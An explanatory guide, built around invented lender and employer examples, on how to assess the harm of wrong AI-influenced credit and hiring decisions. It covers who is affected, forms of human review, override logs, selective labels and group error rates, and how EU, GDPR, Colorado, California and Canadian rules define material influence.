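# Assessing Stakes and Affected People When AI Influences Financial and Employment Decisions

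## What are decision stakes, and why do they matter when AI is used on people?

Decision stakes are the harm a wrong decision does to the people it affects. A wrongly refused loan can leave one person with a slightly more expensive loan from another lender, and another without the car they need to get to work. The stakes depend on how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it and how many people suffer it.

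Lenders, employers and public agencies increasingly use software to help judge people. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of surveyed firms used AI for some purpose by November 2024, up from 58% in 2022. According to *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, The Stack's trade-press report on the survey, only 2% of use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making, but another 55% involved some automated decision-making. In 24% of this larger group, the model could make a range of decisions on its own and needed human oversight only for critical or ambiguous ones. In the euro area, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking* that banks' use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection rose strongly between 2023 and 2024.

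Automation may have gone further in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many of them were probably relying on decisions made without any real human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding points to a possible problem but does not establish how common it is.

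Organisations mostly adopt these tools because their staff don't have time to read everything. Checking every output by hand would use up most of the time saved, but errors go uncorrected if nobody checks. An organisation that knows the stakes can decide which outputs are worth having a person check.

The deployer is the organisation that uses a system on people, and the developer ("provider" in EU law) is the company that builds or supplies it. One organisation can be both. For example, most of the 13 banks that took part in European Central Bank (ECB) workshops said they built their credit-scoring and fraud models in-house (*AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025).

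### Two invented cases

A lender and an employer serve as running examples from here on. Both are invented, and so are all their figures.

The lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans. Its AI approves 7,000 people, of whom 350 default, and declines 3,000, of whom 600 would have repaid.

| | Repays, or would have | Defaults, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
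| Declined | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,250 | 2,750 | 10,000 |

A real lender could fill in only the first row with confidence. It finds out which of its borrowers default, but it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have handled the loan. It can estimate the second row, for instance from how those applicants repay other lenders.

The employer receives 1,000 applications for 10 posts. Its AI ranks the applicants and passes the top 50 to a recruiter. Nobody reads the other 950. This ratio of applications to posts is realistic. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. The case includes no figure for how many of the 950 could have done the job, because an employer in this position would not know.

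### From data to outcome

One of the lender's 600 is a woman who wants to replace her car. Her application form and credit file supply data on her income, existing debts and any missed payments. The model turns the data into an AI output, which here is a score for how likely she is to default. The term "AI output" covers anything a system produces about a person, including a ranking, recommendation, flag, summary or action. A rule compares her score with the lender's cut-off and produces the decision, which is to refuse her the loan. The outcome is what happens to her next, which is that she has no loan and perhaps no car.

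People can step in at several points in this process. Before she applies, staff choose the cut-off and the data the model uses. While her application is open, an underwriter can correct a wrong entry in her file, or read the application alongside the score and approve it despite the score. After the refusal, she can ask someone to review the decision. An auditor might examine her file months later.

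Only the underwriter can prevent the harm to her entirely. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this stage as potentially the most consequential because a person can still act before the output takes effect. The people who set the cut-off shape thousands of decisions, but they don't look at her case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes the same point about the managers and psychologists who help configure hiring tools. They do this work long before any real applicant appears, so it cannot change a particular result.

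An AI system's output often informs a decision that a person then signs. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes several ways this happens in federal departments. The system may give an officer a summary or score, recommend an option, or make an earlier decision in a series that leads to the final one.

The employer's AI does the last of these. The recruiter chooses all ten hires, but the AI's ranking has already eliminated 950 applications before the recruiter opens a file. An AI output that affects the substance of a decision in this way has material influence on it, no matter who formally makes the decision. The legal tests for material influence vary between jurisdictions.

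### Two kinds of error

A lender makes a false decline when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and a false approval when it lends to someone who then defaults. In hiring, the equivalent of a false decline is a false rejection, where the employer turns away someone who could have done the job well.

Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but those labels can mislead when the subject is harm to people, because the same label can cover very different harms. In the CV-filter example in the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), a false positive is an unqualified candidate who gets an interview, which wastes some time. In a banking example from the EDPS, it is a legitimate payment that the system flags as fraud, which can leave an honest customer unable to pay. Naming each error by what happened to the person avoids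 this confusion.

A single accuracy figure is not much help either. The lender's AI classifies 9,050 of its 10,000 applicants correctly, or 90.5%. A lender that approved everybody would be right 72.5% of the time. It would wrongly decline nobody, but 2,750 borrowers would default. The gap between those percentages does not show who is better off under which policy.

To see why the two sides can lose such different amounts, suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender £300, a default costs it £3,000 (again, invented figures), and 100 applicants each have a 10% chance of defaulting. If the lender accepts them all, it can expect to earn £27,000 from the 90 who repay and lose £30,000 on the 10 who default, so it does better to refuse all 100.

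Ninety of those refusals are false declines. To the lender, losing £300 of income on each is a sensible price for avoiding ten defaults. Its calculation leaves out the losses to the 90 applicants, which could be many times £300 for someone who loses a job because they have no car. So a lender can set its cut-off carefully by its own standards and still make many errors that are costly to other people.

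Lowering the cut-off helps some applicants but can harm others. A false approval costs the lender most of the money and leaves the borrower with a debt she cannot pay and a damaged credit record.

In the ICO's CV example, a false rejection means that the candidate misses an opportunity and the organisation misses a good candidate. These losses are rarely equal. An employer with 50 strong applications may never notice the one it lacks, while the applicant has lost her chance at the post. Her loss is hard to measure and easy to ignore because she might not have been hired anyway, since 990 of the 1,000 applicants would have been turned down whomever the employer chose.

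### The four steps of an assessment

An assessment of stakes takes the following steps, in this order:

1. Find the outcome that the AI output changes. For the employer this is who gets a recruiter's attention, which happens well before anyone decides whom to hire.
2. Find who is affected. The affected population is everyone whose outcome the system can change, including people who never learn that a decision was made. For the employer that means all 1,000 applicants, although the recruiter meets at most 50 of them.
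3. Grade the harm of a wrong decision by its severity, duration, reversibility and the number of people who suffer it.
4. Set the depth of review: how many cases a person examines, at what point, with what information and time, and with what authority to change the result.

The size of a loan is a poor guide to how much a refusal harms the applicant. A few hundred pounds for a boiler repair in January may matter more to one household than a much larger loan for a new kitchen does to another. Starting at the fourth step with a rule of thumb, such as sending large loans to a human, can miss this difference. Banks in the ECB workshops described something close to that rule, with more human oversight for larger or riskier applications, complex products and higher-impact decisions, while small retail loans sometimes went through automatically. This makes sense for the bank, because the size of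 a loan is roughly what it stands to lose.

### The forms of human review

Human review means that a person examines a case and can change the result, before or after it takes effect. Some arrangements that organisations describe as having a "human in the loop" do not meet this definition. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, the phrase meant only that staff would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. An explanation may be useful, but it does not change the decision.

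With no review, the AI output takes effect directly, as it does for the employer's 950. This can also happen when a person clicks to confirm the decision. In a case study in the ICO's chapter, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. The same chapter cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

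Sampling afterwards means staff check a selection of cases after the decisions have taken effect. This can be enough for clerical work, and the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts it for repetitive processes such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text. The ICO's *Human review* recommends documenting the sampling method and size, and logging cases where a reviewer overrides the AI. Sampling helps the deployer assess the system but does little for the individual. The EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened, and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. Its paper suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

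Review on appeal begins when the affected person asks for it. Under UK law, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision can obtain human intervention. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026; ADM means automated decision-making) says that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to the data behind it. The organisation has one month to act on the request, or up to three if the case is complex. Spot checks do not satisfy this duty because the affected person did not request them. Australian guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, also calls for a timely opportunity to challenge significant government actions that AI has materially influenced. The weakness of review on appeal is that people must know there is a decision to challenge. The woman refused a car loan knows this, but an applicant among the 950 may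 know only that the employer never called.

In review before the decision, a person looks at the case and the AI output together while the result is still open. In the ICO's example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview responses, with their CVs to hand, and then decides whether each one progresses. This review needs to cover every candidate, but the invented employer gives it only to its top 50. The ICO found the same split among real employers, sometimes within a single hiring round. A manager considered the successful candidates' answers, while unsuccessful candidates got only a low score and a rejection.

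An independent human decision goes further, because someone judges the case without seeing the AI output. The deployer can then let that judgment stand or compare it with the AI output. This approach is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The EDPS describes a version from radiology, in which clinicians form a first opinion before they see the system's output. This approach takes the most labour, since the person does the whole job instead of only checking the result.

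Whichever form of review a deployer picks, its value depends on how often reviewers are right to intervene. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. If underwriters re-read all 3,000 of the lender's declines and approved 300 of the 600 applicants who would have repaid and 240 of the 2,400 who would have defaulted, their detection rate on those declines would be 50% and their wrongful override rate 10%.

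## How can you tell which outcome an AI system changes?

An AI system changes an outcome if a different output, or no output, would have led to a different result for the person. Researchers call that other result the counterfactual. The counterfactual is easy to work out for the woman who wants a car loan. If no underwriter looks at her case, a score on the other side of the cut-off would have got her the loan.

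Changing an AI system's output and removing it can lead to different conclusions about the system's effect. Changing the output shows how much the existing process depends on it, while removing it compares the system with whatever the organisation would do instead, so someone has to decide what that is. Suppose an employer uses a ranking to select 50 of 1,000 applicants' CVs for a recruiter to read. If the employer would otherwise pick 50 at random, each applicant would have a 5% chance of reaching the recruiter, and the ranking raises that to 100% for 50 applicants and lowers it to zero for the other 950. If the employer would otherwise pay temporary staff to read every CV, the ranking leaves 950 CVs unread.

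The comparison should start with the first thing the output changes, which for the employer is whose applications get read. An employer that looked only at who gets hired could truthfully tell almost any of the 950 applicants that the ranking probably did not keep her from getting the job.

A single case can also mislead. An applicant might fail both the lender's score and a separate check on whether she can afford the repayments. A better score alone would not get her the loan, although the score still determines the outcome for many other applicants. A deployer therefore needs to test many cases.

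### Measuring the influence

The simplest test is to replay old cases with altered outputs. If a fixed rule turns the score into a decision, the lender can change the scores, rerun the rule and count how many decisions change. If a person makes the decision, the lender could give each of 200 old applications to two underwriters, with a high-risk score in one copy and a low-risk score in the other. If they approve 30% of the high-risk copies and 70% of the low-risk ones, the score changes the approval rate by 40 percentage points. (The figures in this and the other tests below are invented.) The results may not match real decisions, because the underwriters know no real loan depends on their answers and may read more carefully than they would on a busy day.

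Randomly withholding the output in some live cases avoids this problem. Suppose the lender's underwriters normally see the score before deciding. In a trial, the system scores 2,000 applicants but hides the scores for a random half from the underwriters.

| | Approved, score shown | Approved, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 300 low scorers in each half | 30 (10%) | 150 (50%) |
| 700 high scorers in each half | 670 (96%) | 550 (79%) |
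| All 1,000 in each half | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

The score changes who gets loans without changing how many people get them. It cuts a low scorer's chance of approval from 50% to 10%, but the overall approval rate in the bottom row is the same in both halves. A manager who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the score makes no difference.

The lender has now lent to 150 low scorers without using the score, so it can also see how many of them repay, which it could not do before. They are probably better risks than the low scorers the underwriters refused, so their record can't represent all low scorers, but it is better than no record. Some applicants in the trial may get a worse decision than they would have with the score, so the trial is easier to justify if it covers a small share of cases for a limited time.

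If the process has a cut-off, the deployer can compare people just above and just below it without running an experiment. Applicants who score 599 and 600 are much alike. If the lender approves 5% of those just under 600 and 92% of those just over it, the cut-off accounts for most of the gap. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity. It fails if staff or applicants can adjust a score to get it past the cut-off, or if another rule also takes effect at 600. It also reveals little about people far from the cut-off. The employer could compare its 50th and 51st applicants in the same way, but it would need to pool many hiring rounds because each supplies only one such pair.

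### What an override log can and cannot prove

Many organisations have a log of how often staff override the AI. It is the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread.

Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the AI in 20 of them, or 2%. For a trial, staff in both offices write down their own view of each case before they see the AI's output. In the first office, their view differs from the output in 25 cases. They keep their view in 20 and follow the output in 5, so the AI changes 5 decisions. In the second office, their view differs from the output in 300 cases. They keep their view in 20 and follow the output in 280. Both offices have the same override rate, but the AI changes 56 times as many decisions in the second.

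A low override rate doesn't prove whether the AI has a lot of influence or a little. Staff might be following its recommendations, or they might have reached the same decisions without it. You can tell the difference only if the log records both the reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation and the final decision.

A low override rate also doesn't prove that the AI is accurate. If underwriters reviewed the lender's 3,000 declines and overrode none of them, the 600 people who would have repaid would still have no loan. The reviewers' first views don't settle this, since the reviewers may be wrong. Assessing accuracy requires other evidence, such as later repayments or a more thorough check of the facts.

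An override log also covers only the cases that someone could have overridden. If the employer's recruiter rejected half of the 50 applicants the AI recommended, she would appear to be using independent judgment, but the log would omit the 950 applicants she never saw.

### The purpose test in the EU AI Act

Legal definitions of influence don't depend on experiments like these. An organisation can mostly apply them on paper, and they disagree with one another.

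The EU AI Act starts from a system's purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. A system with a listed purpose is high-risk unless it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3) and does not profile people. The EU has postponed the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

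The main guide to the meaning of the four conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines also seem to be unfinished, since Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article for employers dated 12 November, still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year.

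The conditions share one rationale, which is that a system meeting any of them usually has no material influence on the decision. The European Commission reads them narrowly:

- **A narrow procedural task (a).** The system may convert documents into structured data, sort them into fixed categories or find duplicates. It may sort school applications by the grade applied for. Once it labels material "useful" or "less useful", or gives it a score or rank, it is making a value judgement and the exemption no longer applies.
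- **Improving the result of completed human work (b).** The system may flag a contradiction in a finished decision or make the wording clearer. It may not produce a substantially different answer or change anyone's legal or economic position.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions (c).** The system may compare finished decisions with earlier ones and point out those that look inconsistent. This is the most generous condition, since a person may then change a decision because of what the system found. But that person must properly reconsider the case, and the system may not propose a new outcome.
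- **A preparatory task (d).** The system may index files, or find the legal provisions that an official will need. It may not evaluate or make a recommendation about the particular case.

A provider that meets one condition does not also have to show that its system is safe. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look up the exemption before buying. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

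The profiling exception rules out most of the exemptions that the four conditions would otherwise allow. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, economic situation or performance at work. A system that does this for a listed use is always high-risk, even if the person it evaluates is not the applicant. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies, which condition (c) could exempt. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so it loses the exemption. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, as long as the system doesn't use those facts to predict or judge anything.

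Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component extracts data from CVs, another matches the data to the vacancy and a third assembles a shortlist, the European Commission would assess all three as a single system. The same goes for agentic systems, in which AI components carry out a series of linked actions. A component can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't shape outputs that materially influence a case. An interview scheduler that runs after a person has chosen the interviewees would plausibly qualify.

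General-purpose products such as chatbots are harder to classify because the provider may never mention recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft, a product sold as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk if the provider does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

If the provider rules them out properly and an employer uses the chatbot to sift CVs anyway, the employer can become the provider in law. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law-firm commentary in Data Protection Report, warns that building an AI agent to sift CVs can have the same effect. The employer would then need to produce technical documentation and have the system's conformity assessed.

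The Act's categories do not always match the potential harm. According to the European Commission, a system that assesses the creditworthiness of a business owner who backs her company's loan is outside the credit-scoring category, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still lose her own money if the company does not repay the loan.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

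The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a different test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. On its face, Article 22 would not apply to a lender that has an employee make the final decision.

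The Court of Justice limited this in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan and gave it to a bank, which refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in protection, because the decision would have been the bank's alone, and the bank could not have explained the score as SCHUFA could.

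The judgment makes the question depend on evidence rather than job titles. The tests above can help show whether a bank draws strongly on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everybody with a low score should replay some of those files with the score hidden before it claims that its staff decide independently. The wording of Article 22 could change, since Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec (2026) said in *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* that the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

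### Colorado, California and Canada

Colorado comes closest to writing the counterfactual question into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version prepared for the governor's signature, sets duties from 1 January 2027 for technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Technology does so if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. That last phrase seems to cover a ranking that changes which files a recruiter opens, even if nobody can prove that a particular applicant would have got the job.

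The bill excludes advertising, fraud prevention, narrow procedural tasks and clerical uses. It also excludes systems that summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use, so an employer that sets one up to judge applicants would lose the exclusion. The bill also defines meaningful human review, but uses the term for the reconsideration a person can request after an adverse decision, so a reviewer's presence does not by itself take a system outside the law.

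The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If one person meets all three requirements, these rules do not apply to the technology. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including lending and hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

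Canada's federal government has the broadest test. Its directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada, the test is whether the system assists or replaces human judgement. Both simple sets of rules and machine-learning models can qualify. Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent is in scope, whereas Colorado excludes fraud prevention. Applying an age limit set by regulation is out of scope because it requires no judgement, and so is checking that an applicant has filled in every field. The directive binds only federal departments, and some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt.

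### Should a human reviewer change the classification?

The European Commission holds that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system has a high-risk purpose. It can help a provider show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Under California's rules, by contrast, a business can avoid coverage by adding a sufficiently capable reviewer.

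The EU's purpose test suits providers because they have to classify a product before anyone uses it. They know what they built the system to do, but not whether a customer will give recruiters twenty minutes or twenty seconds for each CV. The test also removes the incentive to hire someone just to click "confirm". However, it ignores how the system is used in practice. A hiring tool counts as high-risk whether recruiters accept every ranking or would make the same choices without it.

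California's rules place further duties on a business when no reviewer is in a position to stop an error. A business avoids these duties by giving reviewers training, information and authority, which is reasonable if the reviewers use that authority well. But the requirements cover what a reviewer knows, does and may do, not how often the AI's output changes her mind. Staff in the second of the two offices above could meet all three requirements and still defer to the AI in 280 of the 300 cases where they first disagreed with it. The business also has an obvious interest in saying that its reviewers analyze the output, and an outsider would struggle to tell real analysis from a quick glance.

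Colorado's test fits the counterfactual question better than either of these, but it is harder to apply in advance. A business may have to use a system for some time before it knows how much the output affects outcomes, and "more than trivial" leaves much room for disagreement. Canada avoids most of that disagreement by covering nearly everything that assists an officer's judgement, but this means paperwork for systems that turn out to change little. A government, which owes people a fair procedure anyway, can accept that paperwork more easily than a small employer can.

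The EU and Canadian tests are safer for deciding which systems to examine, because neither lets a deployer skip the examination by pointing to a reviewer. But they are poor evidence of how much a system matters once it is in use. A deployer falls outside California's rules if its reviewer meets three requirements, but meeting them doesn't show that the AI has little influence.

### Four recruitment tools

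The differences are clearest in tools used at different stages of hiring. The Canadian column applies only if a federal department uses the tool.

| Tool | EU AI Act (draft guidelines) | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV summariser | Exempt if it only organises facts; high-risk if it evaluates | Outside if a recruiter really decides | Outside unless it makes an influential inference | Outside if the recruiter meets the three requirements | Covered |
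| CV ranker | High-risk | Covers applicants rejected unread | Covered | Covers applicants rejected unread | Covered |
| Job-advert targeter | High-risk if it profiles people or limits access to jobs | Depends how seriously a missed advert affects someone | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
| Writer of job requirements | Exempt if a person sets the qualifications; high-risk if the AI does | Outside if it uses no personal data | Outside if it uses no personal data | Outside if it uses no personal data | Unclear |

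**The CV summariser** is the hardest case to classify. The European Commission's draft exempts a tool that organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, an error the final version may correct.) A tool that produces competence profiles which affect shortlisting is high-risk. Many summarisers built on language models fall between the two because they don't score applicants but do select what to leave out. A summary that mentions a two-year gap in employment but omits the applicant's explanation that they were caring for a parent may do as much damage as a low score.

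The employer can test this by randomly giving some recruiters the full CVs and others only the summaries, then comparing whom they choose. In California, it should also check whether recruiters look at anything besides the summary, because those who don't may fail the requirement to analyse other relevant information.

**The CV ranker** is high-risk in the EU even if recruiters are free to ignore it. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that produces a "top 5" list which recruiters may override, and the tool is high-risk because the list is a main input to their decision. Under the GDPR and California's rules, the result depends on the applicant's rank. The employer's top 50 applicants have had a human decision, provided that the recruiter properly reviewed them, but the other 950 have not.

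To measure the ranker's influence, the employer could add ten randomly chosen CVs from the 950 to the recruiter's pile without marking them. If she picks one of the ten for interview, the best estimate is that she would have picked 95 of the 950, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two or three to more than 400. The employer would need to repeat this over many rounds before relying on the estimate.

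**The job-advert targeter** determines who learns about a job. The European Commission considers it always high-risk if it profiles people, and says it can be high-risk without profiling if it meaningfully affects access to work. Placing an advert on a nursing website because nurses read it is outside the category, since any visitor can see the advert. Colorado and California exclude advertising altogether. Those exclusions leave out the people least likely to notice an error. Someone who never sees the advert never applies, so no employer has a file on her and no recruiter can override the outcome. Showing the advert to a random group without targeting, and comparing who applies, would at least reveal what kinds of people the targeting leaves out.

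**The tool that writes job requirements** may handle no personal data, which puts it outside most of these laws. The European Commission exempts it if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications and the AI only writes them up. If the AI chooses the qualifications, the system is high-risk, because qualifications can strongly affect who succeeds. Suppose it adds a degree requirement to a post that has never had one. The employer could apply the old and new requirements to last year's 1,000 applicants and find that the change makes 180 of them ineligible. That figure would not include people without degrees who will read the new advert and decide not to apply, and old applications cannot show how many there will be.

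## Who is affected, and which of them bear the errors?

The people affected by a system include some who don't appear in its log, where most deployers would begin listing them. Among them are people who didn't apply because of a new degree requirement, and the family of a man whose loan the lender refused.

The deployer can make a fuller list of affected people by starting from the outcome. This list includes people who could have had the loan or the job but never entered the process, and people who live with the result of a decision about someone else.

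### Listing the population

For the invented lender and employer, the list might look like this:

| | The lender | The employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 people who asked for a loan | 1,000 people who applied for a post |
| People who never applied | Those who never saw the offer | Those who never saw the advert, or read the requirements and gave up |
| People already inside | Borrowers whose credit limit or interest rate depends on the score | Workers who want an internal post |
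| People in old records | Former customers who might get a new offer | Past applicants who might suit a new vacancy |
| The self-employed | Sole traders and company owners with uneven income | Freelancers whose work history looks like a series of gaps |
| People tied to the applicant | Guarantors, joint borrowers and dependants | Dependants |

People who never applied are the hardest to count, but the employer can compare its applicants with the people who could do the job. If 30% of the qualified electricians within commuting distance are over 50 but only 12% of the applicants are (invented figures), something is keeping older electricians away. It might be the targeting of the advert, but it might also be the pay or the shifts, so the comparison reveals a gap to investigate but not its cause.

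Existing customers and past applicants can be affected without doing anything. A lender can rescore its borrowers every month and lower some of their credit limits. These borrowers haven't applied for anything new, so they have no reason to expect a decision or ask for a review. Workday, a large US supplier of human resources software, has a feature called Fetch that finds past applicants for recruiters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If such a tool never suggests a past applicant, that person will not find out.

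Different errors affect different people tied to an applicant. A guarantor has promised to pay if the borrower doesn't, so a false approval can cost her money even though the lender never scored her, while a false decline costs her nothing. Either error can harm the applicant's children.

Keeping these counts separate is better than adding them up, because a total that mixes guarantors with people who scrolled past an advert would be large and hard to use.

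### The repayments nobody sees

Even a lender that knows whom its decisions affect cannot tell which applicants it wrongly refused, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the outcome a model tries to predict, and the lender's decisions determine which labels it sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). In that setting, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have appeared. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring alongside credit, child welfare and policing as fields where it arises.

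Loan outcomes can be missing for most of the applications in a dataset. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub issued loans for 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, or 86%, and nobody knows how those loans would have turned out.

A lender that checks its model only against its own borrowers will therefore overestimate how well the model works. The invented lender would find that 95% of the people it approved repaid, but that figure would leave out all 600 false declines. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for applicants as a whole. The error can also persist if the lender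 retrains the model on last year's borrowers, because that data doesn't show whether the people it wrongly refused would have repaid.

### Filling the gap

The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random share of the people the model would decline. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes a form of this, which computer scientists call exploration. It works because the lender picks the borrowers at random, so on average they resemble everyone else the model would have declined.

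The test is also expensive. Suppose the invented lender approves 5% of its 3,000 declines, or 150 people. About 30 would repay and 120 would default. If the lender earns £300 on each repaid loan and loses £3,000 on each default, as before, the test costs about £351,000. It also leaves 120 people who did not choose to take part in an experiment with debts they cannot pay.

The lender can reduce the damage by keeping the test loans small and leaving out anyone who fails the affordability check. It can also concentrate on applicants just below the cut-off. If it approves 10% of them and 1% of those further down, it counts each borrower from the first group as 10 applicants and each from the second as 100. But small loans are easier to repay, so the results may not apply to larger ones. The estimate is also unreliable when it depends on a few borrowers who each represent 100 applicants.

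Credit bureaus offer cheaper evidence. Some of the 3,000 will have borrowed elsewhere, and their credit files show whether they repaid. But these people are not typical of the 3,000, because another lender chose them, perhaps using information the first lender lacked. They may also have paid a higher rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants who found no lender leave no repayment record.

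When people make the decisions, their disagreements can help show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose that similar applications go to a strict underwriter and a lenient one. The lenient underwriter approves some borrowers whom the strict one would have refused, and the lender can see whether they repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a statistical method from this idea. The researchers tested it on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known outcomes, hiding some of those outcomes. The method needs cases to reach underwriters more or less by chance, and it reveals little about applicants whom every underwriter refuses.

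Finally, a lender can extrapolate from the people it approved to the people it refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this on consumer loans. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but only 19.7% of the funded ones. The study simulated an outcome for every applicant, including those refused, and compared models trained only on funded applications with models that extrapolated to rejected applicants. The models that extrapolated separated good risks from bad ones better than any model trained only on funded applications, and only one of the latter had a smaller disparity between groups.

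Extrapolating to refused applicants requires some borrowers who resemble them. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 in 2012, and 46% of the applications in *Hidden Tails* fell below that. None of those 180,903 applications led to a loan, so any estimate of how such loans would have turned out assumes that the pattern above 660 continues below it. Data from above 660 cannot test that assumption.

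### The lender's errors by group

Suppose the lender has done this work and has good estimates for two groups of applicants, divided, for example, by race, sex or age.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 5,940 | 1,310 | 7,250 |
| Declined | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| False declines | 330 | 270 | 600 |
| False approvals | 290 | 60 | 350 |
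| Approval rate | 73.75% | 55% | 70% |
| False-decline rate | 5.6% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Default rate among borrowers | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The false-decline rate is the number of false declines divided by the number of people who would have repaid. For Group A that is 330 out of 5,940, and for Group B it is 270 out of 1,310. A person in Group B who would repay is almost four times as likely to be refused as a person in Group A who would repay. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but receives 45% of the false declines. The overall error rate of 9.5% does not show this disparity, because most of the applicants are in Group A.

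The bottom row of the table is the only measure of error that the lender can calculate from its own loan book. It looks fine because borrowers from the two groups default at almost the same rate, and a manager could show it to a regulator in good faith.

The model's errors account for 10 of the 18.75 percentage points in the approval gap. A model that made no mistakes would approve exactly the people who would repay, which is 74.25% of Group A and 65.5% of Group B, so a gap of 8.75 points would remain. That remaining gap could also be unfair, because Group B may find it harder to repay for reasons that are themselves unjust, such as lower pay.

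These estimates are less precise for the smaller group. A 5% random sample of Group B's 900 declines contains 45 people. If 14 of them repaid, the true share of wrong declines could plausibly be from about 20% to 46%, or 180 to 410 people, so the lender would know that it had a problem but not how large it was.

Group membership may also be unknown. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender with 125,345 applicants for three-year loans, estimated each person's race from their surname and where they live, using a method called BISG. The main results weighted applicants by their probability of belonging to each group, and a second version assigned each person to the most likely group. Both approaches put some people in the wrong group, and the error is hard to detect for any one applicant.

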